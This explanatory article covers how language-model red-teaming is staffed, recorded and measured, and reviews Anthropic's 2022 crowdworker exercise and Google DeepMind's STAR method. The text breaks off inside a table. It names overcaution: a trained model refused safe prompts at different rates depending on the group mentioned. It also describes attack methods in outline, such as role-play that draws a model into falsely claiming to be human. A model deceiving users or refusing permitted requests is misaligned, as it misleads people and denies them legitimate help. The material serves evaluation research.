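# Division of labour, record-keeping and accountability in red-teaming language models

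## Who does what in a red-team exercise and what gets written down

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately attacking it, with permission, to find harmful or unsafe behaviour before others do. A language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in most attacks the attacker types ordinary messages to try to get the model to break a rule set by its developer. The attackers, known as testers or red teamers, may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, paid members of the public or other AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed the term, and AI developers took it from them.

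Red-teaming is separate from benchmarking, which scores every model on the same fixed questions. A red team changes its approach according to how the model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this freedom to adapt as a key advantage of red-teaming, but warns that a team which finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low. Microsoft gives the two jobs to different teams because, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, and new models bring new kinds. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that the most reused dataset was AdvBench, a fixed list of 520 harmful requests. Work of that kind falls between benchmarking and red-teaming, because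 researchers try different attacks using the same requests.

### One finding from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot. One of its rules is that the model must never claim to be human to a user who sincerely wants to know. The stages in this example are typical, and the Japan AI Safety Institute sets out a similar sequence in its red-teaming guide. Companies divide the jobs differently and often give several to one person.

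| Stage | Who is responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exercise lead | Test plan, with model version, rules and known gaps |
| Assignment | Coordinator | List of testers, their expertise, access and instructions |
| Attack | Tester | Notes on aim and method |
| Transcript | Tester or logging software | The full exchange, including any tool use |
| Judgement | Annotators, with an arbitrator for disputes | Each vote and the reasons for it |
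| Severity rating | Safety specialist | Rating and grounds |
| Fix | Engineer | Description of the change, linked to the finding |
| Retest | A tester with no part in the fix | New transcripts and a new count |
| Sign-off | Named manager or committee | Dated approval and remaining risks |
| Publication | Editor of the public report | Published text and a list of what the company left out |

The exercise lead starts by choosing six rules to test, in English and Spanish, and writes down that nobody will test voice calls. These choices determine the exercise's coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible harms it tests, and also shape what counts as harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design, build or reuse red-teaming datasets. They argue that practitioners construct harmfulness through their choice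 of prompts, categories and metrics.

A coordinator then assigns one tester the rule about claiming to be human. Assignment matters because testers who are short of time tend to go back to whatever breaks easily. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in crowdsourced exercises.

The tester draws the model into a long role-play, then steps out of the story and sincerely asks whether a person is typing. The model says yes and names a home town. Because a model's replies vary, the tester runs the conversation 50 times and gets the false claim in six. Software stores all 50 transcripts, including the 44 without the false claim, because without them nobody could later work out how often the attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had to run new experiments for their study of published attacks, *Comparison requires valid measurement*,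 because the existing logs were not enough for a reanalysis.

Two annotators read the transcripts separately and judge whether the model broke the rule. One says it did, but the other thinks the question was still part of the story. An arbitrator, who decides when annotators disagree, sides with the first because the tester had written that the game was over. Both votes stay on file, and the exercise lead adds a sentence about fiction to the rule. A safety specialist rates the severity as moderate because the lie could mislead a lonely user but takes a long set-up to produce. The failure, the evidence for it and the rating make up a finding.

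An engineer adds training examples in which the model steps out of a story to answer honestly. When a new tester repeats the 50 conversations, the false claim does not recur, but the model now interrupts ordinary bedtime stories to say it is an AI, so the engineer has to try again. Majumdar and colleagues call for checking that a fix creates no new problem, and regard red-teaming without such follow-through as being for show.

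Fifty conversations without a failure are also weaker evidence of a successful fix than they look. If the fix had only cut the failure rate to one in 50, a retest of 50 conversations would still show no failures about 36% of the time (0.98^50). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers rare harms, using a test of 520 prompts to compare true failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. Finding no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence either way. A single failure is more informative, multiplying those odds by 1.54. For more common harms, finding no failures is the more informative result. If the choice is between one in 100 and one in 200, it cuts the odds of the higher rate nearly fourteenfold.

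The head of product, or a committee at some developers, then signs off on the release, recording the approval and the remaining risk. The company largely decides for itself how much risk to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

Finally, the company adds a sentence to the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks. The sentence reports that earlier versions sometimes claimed to be human in long role-plays and that further training has reduced this. Readers learn about the six in 50, the split vote and the spoiled bedtime stories only if the company chooses to publish them. Those details are in the internal file. If somebody has dated and linked its entries, the file is an audit trail, a record that lets someone else reconstruct what the company tested,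 who tested it, what the result was and what happened next. When outsiders review the tests, they also have to choose how much to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of options, from no public information about the review to a detailed report.

### Keeping the jobs apart

In the example, the tester wanted the attack to count, the engineer wanted the finding closed, and the head of product had a launch date to meet. Anyone who holds two of these jobs can settle the conflict privately, leaving no disagreement on file, so many organisations separate them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes.

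Splitting the jobs takes time, and knowledge gets lost at each handover. An annotator who did not run the attack may miss what the tester was trying to do, or may be unable to check the model's answer. Wan and colleagues met this problem in their own labelling. Someone who programs can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. An engineer who sees only a written ticket can fix the one conversation it describes without fixing the underlying weakness. Some methods bring attackers and fixers closer together. Since nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe, Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair to make it as hard to break as possible. Repairs can also introduce new risks, so they suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence go on continuously together, may work better than a single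 round of red-teaming. Working this closely helps people find and fix problems, but it is a poor arrangement for deciding whether a fix worked. For that decision, bringing in a new tester and new annotators is probably worth the delay.

Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that would recommend it often has no power to block it. They think mixed teams could help, provided that someone also has to disclose what the team recommended and what the company did about it.

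### Attack success rate

Researchers usually summarize an exercise by its attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge says produced a harmful response. The judge may be a human annotator or a judge model, which is a language model that scores responses in a human's place. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers, and 66 of them report this rate. The rate is easy to calculate, but deciding what counts as an attack and what counts as a success is hard.

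In the invented exercise, six of 50 conversations succeeded, a rate of 12%. An exercise lead could instead count goals, treating a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. The tester had one goal and reached it, so the rate would be 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on the same model, with reported rates of 89% and 31%. The comparison used the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the first attack, but only a single response for the second. An attack that works one time in 100 will work at least once in 392 tries with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the gap between the two rates is weak evidence of which attack is better.

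Errors by the judge distort the rate as well. If *a* is the true share of harmful responses, the rate that a judge will report on average is:

(share of harmful responses caught × *a*) + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged × (1 − *a*))

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both fail on exactly half of the attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured attack success rate will be 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second model, the measured rate will be 46%. The first model will look much worse, although the two are equally unsafe.

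### Agreement between reviewers

One way to check a judge is to have a second one read the same transcripts. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of 100 transcripts as harmful, and they agree on 80 of the 100. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers who each flagged 20 at random would still agree on about 68, mostly on transcripts that neither flagged. They would both flag the same transcript 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

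Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure is low here despite the 80% agreement because the reviewers agreed on only ten of the 30 transcripts that either of them flagged as harmful. Each flagged another ten that the other passed.

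The rarer harmful responses are, the more raw agreement overstates how well an automated judge matches a human. Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges score the same 1,040 responses, from one attack on two models, and compared the verdicts with a human's. OpenAI's Moderation classifier agreed with the human on 92% of responses, differing on 80, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.21. The best judge model reached a kappa of 0.81. Depending on the judge, a model's measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The human's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

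Some of the disagreement was plain error, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb, and some came from real differences over what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, one model produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two of the judges flagged as violence and two others treated as parody. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point and can't be taken as the truth. Still, a success rate is hard to interpret unless the judge and the rule it applied are named, and 23 of the 76 papers did not define harm.

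### What outsiders could see

In a paper subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises on systems that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. They worked from public reports, so they may have missed some of what the companies did. The exercises had little in common. Some used hand-picked experts, some used crowds, and some used a language model to carry out the attacks. Crowd testers spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task and had access to the model only through its ordinary interface. Two developers described testing that lasted six or seven months, and some experts got versions without the safety guardrails.

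No standard governed what the organisers disclosed. Only half of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output. All six revealed problems, but none ended in a decision to withhold the model. The fixes may have been good enough to justify approval, but the companies often said too little about them for anyone else to tell. Feffer and colleagues responded with a list of questions for future exercises, including who will have access to the reports and who is in charge of carrying out the fixes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a workshop paper that draws on the same research, also asks who can verify the reports.

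Reporting has improved unevenly since then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in system cards, and laws in the EU and California require them to share some information about risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers company openness in general, also records some declines. OpenAI, for example, disclosed who supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report should state who the evaluators were, how the developer chose and paid them and what access they had. There is no common international standard yet. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), a planned specification that will cover how to document and report findings, became a registered project only in April 2025. Until a standard like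 it is widely used, outsiders will be able to find out only for some exercises who attacked, who judged, what records the company kept, who could see them and who made the decisions.

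## Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker exercise

Outsiders can answer most of those questions about an exercise that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran between November 2021 and June 2022. The company paid 324 members of the public to attack its language models and let them choose what to attack. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in detail, and Anthropic publicly released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. The exercise was a research project, and the paper does not describe any decision to launch a product based on it.

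### Hiring and instructing the testers

Of the 324 US-based testers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Anthropic found that they could finish at least two sets an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

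Anthropic told the testers to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive and harmful things. It gave them a short list of sample topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Before each attack, the tester wrote a short description of the plan.

At every turn, the interface showed two replies from the model, and the tester picked the more harmful one. Seeing two replies doubled the tester's chances of catching a bad one. The choices also gave Anthropic a large set of labelled pairs for training an automated scorer. Anthropic did not define "harmful" because it considered the concept complex and subjective, so each tester applied a personal standard. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the tester rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

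### How the attacks fell across models and testers

Anthropic tested four versions of each of three model sizes, measured in parameters, the values that a model learns in training. The plain version had one sample conversation to make it behave like a chatbot, while the prompted version had 14 that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In the rejection sampling version, the model wrote 16 replies and the automated scorer picked the two least harmful to show the tester. The reinforcement learning version was trained further to write replies that the scorer would rate highly.

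| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 | 7,138 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 | 8,316 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 | 23,507 |

Anthropic assigned testers to models at random and did not tell them which one they were attacking. The largest prompted model received 46% of the attacks because Anthropic needed those comparisons to train the scorer. Anthropic then used the scorer to produce the last two versions, which testers attacked in turn. This was a cycle of attack, repair and retest, but Anthropic made the repairs in bulk rather than fixing findings one at a time and recording each fix beside its finding.

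The work was also spread unevenly, with about 50 testers producing roughly 80% of the attacks. Some relied on templates, asking for an insulting name for one group after another and changing only the group and the first letter. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to the incentives on Mechanical Turk, where workers earn more by finishing more tasks. To check whether prolific or unusually skilled testers had distorted the comparison between models, they used a statistical model that gave each tester a separate baseline, and the main results held.

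Statistical adjustment cannot supply attacks that nobody tried. The models were trained on Python code as well as ordinary text, yet the researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write programs. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found that they could get harmful output by asking the reinforcement learning model to play a malevolent character, but the released dataset does not contain that kind of attack. Letting crowdworkers choose their topics produced a great deal of material, but the amount is a poor guide to how many kinds of attack it covers.

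### Testers as judges of their own attacks

Testers were the first to judge whether their attacks had worked, and on average they reported success about 35% of the time. The pay scheme did not reward high ratings, so they had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. But their standards varied, and they saw two replies at each turn, which made success easier than it would be for a user who sees only one. The 35% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user's attacks on these models would succeed.

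The second measure came from the automated scorer, a language model trained to predict which replies testers would find less harmful. It scored every reply in a conversation, and the researchers kept the worst score. Conversations that testers rated as more successful tended to get scores indicating more harm, though with wide variation. Because the scorer was trained on testers' choices, this correlation is weaker support than a correlation between independent measures would be.

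For a third opinion, Anthropic hired Upwork freelancers to review 1,000 transcripts, about 2.6% of the total, half from the largest prompted model and half from the largest reinforcement learning model. Three of these annotators rated each attack on the same scale the tester had used. Agreement among the tester and the three annotators, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester's rating. The researchers described this agreement as "poor to fair". Testers seem to have judged somewhat differently from the annotators, but kappa does not measure whether they were too generous or too strict.

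This kind of disagreement distorts the 35% figure more than it distorts comparisons between models. Suppose testers recognise 80% of real successes and wrongly count 20% of failures as successes. If 40% of attacks on one model and 20% on another really succeed, testers will report 44% and 32%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the order stays the same. Random assignment helps because a lenient tester is no more likely to be given one model than another, but it doesn't correct for some models' replies being harder to judge. That may have happened with the rejection sampling models, because the researchers thought they often avoided harm by being evasive.

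The paper's best-known result, stated in its abstract, is that models trained with reinforcement learning become harder to attack as they grow. This trend is clear in the automated scores but not in the testers' own ratings. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these models were trained to get good scores from a similar automated scorer, so good results on that measure were to be expected. The annotators reviewed only the largest models, so their reviews cannot settle whether size made a difference. Two other results are stronger because both the automated scores and the testers' ratings support them. Rejection sampling made the models harder to attack, and the 14 sample conversations made little difference.

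### Looking after the people who did the work

The researchers worried that the task might harm the testers and annotators, so they interviewed professionals who had dealt with harmful content at large technology companies. Following their advice, Anthropic warned people about the material before they began and encouraged them to take breaks. Testers could avoid any subject they found upsetting. Annotators had less control over what they read, so the interface let them preview a transcript and skip it. Anthropic restricted the annotation work to Upwork freelancers because its researchers had a closer relationship with them, and kept in daily contact with them on Slack.

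The professionals also recommended paying workers for their time instead of their output, to reduce stress. Anthropic did this for annotators but still paid Mechanical Turk testers per set, which encouraged template attacks. Hourly pay might have improved the data as well as helping the workers.

A survey asked annotators how strongly the work had made them feel ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 1.73 for "attentive", 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", and several people wrote that they enjoyed the task. But the survey was optional and produced only 49 responses from 15 people, all of them annotators in regular contact with the researchers, so it is weak evidence of how the 307 Mechanical Turk workers felt. The 20 participants in a later exercise found red-teaming much more of a strain. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of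 Stereotyping* (2026) describes their 45-minute sessions as mentally demanding and emotionally taxing, and one person asked to stop ten minutes early. The tasks and questionnaires were too different for a direct comparison, but Anthropic's results probably don't apply to testers who attack a model on subjects that affect them personally.

### What others could do with the records

Each entry in the public dataset contains the transcript, the tester's plan and rating, the automated scores, the model's size and version, and an anonymous number for the tester. An outsider can use these to recalculate average success for each model or check how the results change without the most prolific testers. Anthropic did not release the scorer itself, so nobody else can apply it to new transcripts. The dataset's documentation also lists no field for the annotators' success ratings, which are needed to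 check the agreement figures.

The record also has small gaps. The anonymous numbers identifying testers run from 0 to 318, enough for only 319 of the 324. According to the documentation, annotators added topic labels to 1,000 transcripts, but *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) counted labels on only 742. Anthropic hosts the data but does not maintain it, and said at release that it would not correct errors.

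Other researchers soon used the attacks, often replacing the judgements that came with them. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool Meta built to classify messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. The researchers took the opening prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, discarded the replies and had one of Meta's models write new ones. Meta's in-house red team then labelled 13,997 prompts and replies under Meta's own categories, and judged just over half of the prompts to be safe. Many attacks may have started innocently and turned harmful later, but the figure also shows how much the label depends on which part of a conversation the annotator sees. The training data for *WildGuard* (2024), another moderation tool, similarly includes 243 prompts from the red-team dataset and thousands from related Anthropic data, all newly labelled by GPT-4. Google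 researchers needed no labels when they used a sample of the transcripts as a comparison set for *STAR* (2024), a method that gives testers much more detailed instructions.

Public records also let outsiders check the ratings. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used an algorithm to find labels that were inconsistent with those of similar texts. It flagged 12.36% of the labels they had derived from the testers' ratings as probable errors. This is not the testers' error rate, because the researchers had split long conversations into single exchanges and given each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one flagged example, a user asks for help with a plan and the model asks what sort of help. The exchange is harmless by itself but was labelled harmful because its conversation was. People did not fully verify the flags either. When annotators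 checked 1,000 flags from a different dataset, of online comments, they agreed with 415.

The choice of cutoff can also change results considerably. Zhu and colleagues counted a rating of 2 as harmful, whereas Ganguli and colleagues required at least a 3 for success in their agreement check. In their experiments with judge models, Wan and colleagues found that one set of scores from 1 to 5 gave an attack success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Because Anthropic published the original five-point ratings, anyone can try a different cutoff.

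### The 2024 audit of a related dataset

Anthropic also released the Helpful and Harmless dataset in 2022. It consists of pairs of conversations in which a crowdworker marked one as better, and developers use such pairs to train models towards the preferred kind of reply. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited these pairs, not the 38,961 attack transcripts. The audit is still relevant to the red-team exercise because workers in both projects had to choose between two replies without a definition of harm.

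The auditors read about 4,200 conversations that workers had chosen as the less harmful of two. They classed only 11.8% as acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, because the model misunderstood the question or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. The exact shares are uncertain because only one auditor labelled each conversation, but workers clearly preferred many replies that were not safe.

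The workers may have chosen correctly between the two replies, but the interface gave them no way to record that both were bad. This becomes a problem when a developer treats the chosen reply as a good example. The scorer in the red-team exercise also learned from forced choices, so it may have learned to score a confused or evasive reply above a harmful one. That would fit with the evasiveness that Ganguli and colleagues noticed in the rejection sampling models.

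To see what a model might learn from the pairs, the auditors trained three small models on them. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing after training on the helpful portion alone, but after training on the full dataset it refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones. Its refusals of safe prompts varied sharply with the group mentioned, from 20% for "older" to 92% for "African American". The auditors suspected that the model had learned to associate certain groups with harm, since words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless portion, where workers had been trying to provoke the model. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms cut GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts to 23%. However, it also cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 49%, and it did not reduce refusals of safe prompts in one of the other models, so the explanation is plausible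 but incomplete.

### Openness and misuse

Anthropic released its red-team results, although Ganguli and colleagues note that most organisations have strong reasons not to share such material, which can be offensive and embarrassing. They argued for release because other researchers could use the attacks to build safety tools and few could afford to collect their own. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total to at least ten times that.

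The researchers listed several risks of releasing the transcripts. Someone could train a deliberately harmful model on them or use them to find weaknesses in deployed systems. Readers might find the contents upsetting, and critics could pick out the worst examples to embarrass Anthropic. The researchers were also concerned about personal information, because they had found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract it. They used an automated filter to remove conversations that appeared to contain addresses, phone numbers or identity numbers, but warned that some might remain. Anthropic consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, then decided for itself whether to release the transcripts. The researchers said they would have preferred a neutral forum for such decisions.

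The benefits of the release are easy to document because researchers cite the data they use. Anyone who trained a harmful model on it would have little reason to disclose it, so a lack of known cases would be only weak evidence that the data had not been misused. Release still looks like the right decision for this dataset. The attacks targeted early models and often sought little more than insults, and the published ratings exposed problems that a summary would have hidden. The case for publishing every transcript is weaker when a model can give expert help with weapons or when an attack works on a product in use. A developer could then publish the instructions, counts and individual votes, and let trusted outsiders read the dangerous transcripts. The public could not check the labels against the text, but could still see who had judged the transcripts and how often they disagreed.

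It is unclear whether any developer has published a comparable attack record since. Meta made Llama Guard public, but *GuardReasoner* (2025), a paper on a later moderation tool, lists Llama Guard's training data as private. WildGuard's training data is public and useful for building another moderation tool, but it combines synthetic prompts with material from earlier datasets, including Anthropic's, so it does not show how one developer's testers attacked its models and rated the results.

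## How written instructions divide the work

Anthropic let its 2022 crowdworkers choose what to attack, so some kinds of attack went untried. An organiser can prevent some of these gaps by specifying in each tester's instructions which harm to look for. The tester then works out how to produce it. Google DeepMind tried this with human testers in January 2024. In 2026 other researchers published an experiment with AI attackers that measured how much the instructions affect the results.

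### Assigning attacks by parameter

Weidinger and colleagues named the Google DeepMind method STAR, short for SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming. Software writes separate instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with up to five parameters:

- the rule to break, taken from the model's safety policy
- how aggressive to be (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up facts or seeking entertainment
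- the topic, which the tester chooses before starting
- the demographic group to target, if the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes

The 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed proprietary model. After each one, the tester recorded whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other. The paper lists 286 people as annotators and arbitrators, but the exercise had only 313 participants, so at least 198 of them were also testers. Nobody saw the same conversation twice, so no tester could annotate their own attack.

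Google DeepMind paid participants for their time, which gave them no reason to rush or reuse attacks the way Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers did. Attacking took 1,614 hours and judging took 1,622, or about 12 minutes per conversation for each task, so an organiser who budgets mainly for testers will run short of annotators.

To find out whether the instructions had steered the attacks, the researchers compared a sample of STAR conversations with three others. One came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, one from a public contest, and one from ordinary conversations in which users had flagged a bad response. An algorithm sorted them all into 20 clusters, and reviewers gave each cluster a label. These are the shares for six of the clusters:

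| Subject of cluster | STAR | Anthropic 2022 | Flagged by ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Medical and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 0.4% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | 0% | 13% |

STAR's attacks focused on the areas its designers specified, but they were not more spread out than Anthropic's. The three largest clusters held 56% of the STAR sample and 52% of the Anthropic sample. Weidinger and colleagues describe STAR's clustering as low in one passage and as similar to that of the other exercises in another, and the counts fit the second description better. The samples came from different models, whose writing styles may have affected the clustering.

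### Matching annotators to the subject

STAR also chose who would rate an attack by its subject. Medical professionals rated conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers rated those about public debate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the annotators belonged to the group under attack. Weidinger and colleagues chose group members because they may notice harm that others miss and arguably have a better claim to decide what offends them. An experiment could test only the first reason, because the second is about legitimacy and would hold even if outsiders' ratings were just as accurate.

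For the test, the researchers deliberately gave some of these conversations to annotators from outside the group. Insiders judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for outsiders: 30% in the text, 39% in the accompanying table and 38% in an appendix. None of these fits the separate results for the two rules, where outsiders flagged 40% or 41% of hate speech conversations and 41% of stereotype conversations, because a combined rate should fall between the two. The real gap was therefore probably around five percentage points, and the 15 points implied by the text looks like a mistake. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech, which insiders flagged in 50% of conversations, but not for stereotypes, which they flagged in 44%.

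The annotators' written reasons suggest that the two groups were also looking for different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when a user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it, and they were more willing to excuse a response with a disclaimer.

Matching testers to the targeted group made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. Members of the group carried out half of the attacks on it, and got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of them, compared with 29% for other testers. The researchers had expected group members' attacks to be more like real abuse, which a success rate doesn't measure. Still, an organiser who can recruit only a few members of a group would probably do better using them as annotators than as testers.

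Outsiders can be stricter than insiders. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 short posts and exchanges that mentioned one of eight groups. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of them, and outsiders flagged more overall. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ones to posts about Asian people. Suvarna and colleagues call these two kinds of disagreement "amplified harm" and "missed harm", which implies that the insiders are right. STAR's combined figure could conceal similar differences between groups.

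That assumption can be tested where a correct answer exists. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators tried to identify the emotions that writers had reported feeling. Annotators from the writer's own group identified slightly more of them (a median of 60% against 56%) but were no more precise. Shared identity may also matter less than the mix of people in the pool. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image safety, found that demographic groups differed in their ratings, but each group rated images much the same way whether or not they depicted its own identity. On this evidence, legitimacy is the better reason for matching. An organiser who matches annotators for that reason should record which ones were matched, because the choice can shift the result in either direction.

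### When two annotators disagree

Two annotators rated each STAR conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by two or more steps, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third rating with reasons, and all three ratings were kept on file.

Under the two-step threshold, some opposite verdicts never reach an arbitrator. If one annotator answers "probably broke the rule" and the other "probably didn't", their answers are only one step apart. Arbitration therefore deals with confident disagreements and skips many borderline ones. An organiser who needs a yes or no on every conversation would have to send those to an arbitrator too.

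Arbitrators partly agreed with both annotators in most of the cases that reached them. In one such case, the user described racism from white women, and the model replied that not all white women are racist. One annotator thought the model should not have brought up anyone's race in that way. The arbitrator shared some of that unease but decided that the model had not broken the rule, because it had acknowledged the user's experience while rejecting the stereotype.

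The explanations also exposed faults in the rules. Annotators disagreed about whether a story containing a stereotype "promotes" it, and whether a disclaimer excuses what follows. Some blamed the tester for tricking the model into a harmful reply. Votes alone would have shown that people disagreed, but not which word in the rule to fix. Arbitrators were assured in their instructions that neither annotator would learn of the decision. This may have made it easier to be frank, but it also meant that arbitrators didn't correct annotators who had misread a rule.

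Agreement remained moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that can treat a one-step disagreement as less serious than a three-step one, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Anthropic's exercise had reached a kappa of 0.49 for success or failure, but the measures and tasks differ too much for a comparison to show whether STAR's methods helped. In the ModelCitizens data, alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group.

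### The cost of extra parameters

Each new parameter multiplies the number of possible assignments. Suppose an organiser wants 50 conversations for every combination, enough to make a rough estimate of how often each kind of attack succeeds. With invented numbers, the requirement grows like this:

| Parameters in use | Combinations | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rules | 5 | 250 |
| 5 rules × 3 levels of aggression | 15 | 750 |
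| 5 rules × 3 levels × 4 uses | 60 | 3,000 |
| 5 rules × 3 levels × 4 uses × 8 groups | 480 | 24,000 |

If the organiser adds the eight groups but stops at 3,000 conversations, each combination gets about six. An attack that works 30% of the time would then have about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of failing in all six, and the organiser might wrongly conclude that the model resists it.

The 3,000 conversations would still be enough to compare the groups overall. Each group appears in 375 of them, so the organiser can average over rules, levels and uses. Weidinger and colleagues point out that an added parameter need not require more data if it has no important interaction with the others. But the interactions may be what the organiser most needs to know about.

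STAR found that neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, but the combination did. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testing race and gender separately would have missed this. To have enough conversations for the analysis, the researchers limited the crossed categories to four racial groups and two genders, leaving out age, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Recruitment also limits coverage when an organiser promises matched annotators, and the researchers could not recruit as many Asian men, Hispanic men and non-binary people as they had planned.

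### Changing only the instructions

STAR had no comparison group working from open-ended instructions, so it cannot show how much difference its instructions made. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) approached that question with a review and a simulation. The review covered 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated.

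The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies a risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The others are the expertise required, the system under attack and how testers access it, the rules of conduct, the tester's role, the evaluation method, the reporting format, the limits on time or attempts, whether testers work at the same time, and what they get for taking part.

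Human and AI testers tend to receive different instructions. Organisers often tell people what they must not do, such as deleting data, but commonly tell AI attackers to ignore ethical limits. People may attack a model and then judge its response themselves, while automated methods usually give those jobs to separate models. The automated judge's score often goes straight back to the attacker to guide the next attempt.

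For the simulation, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of risk (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically. The researchers ran every attack against five target models, making 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced usable results. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a successful attack.

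| Property of the instructions | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Broad area | 18.3% |
| | Narrower category | 16.1% |
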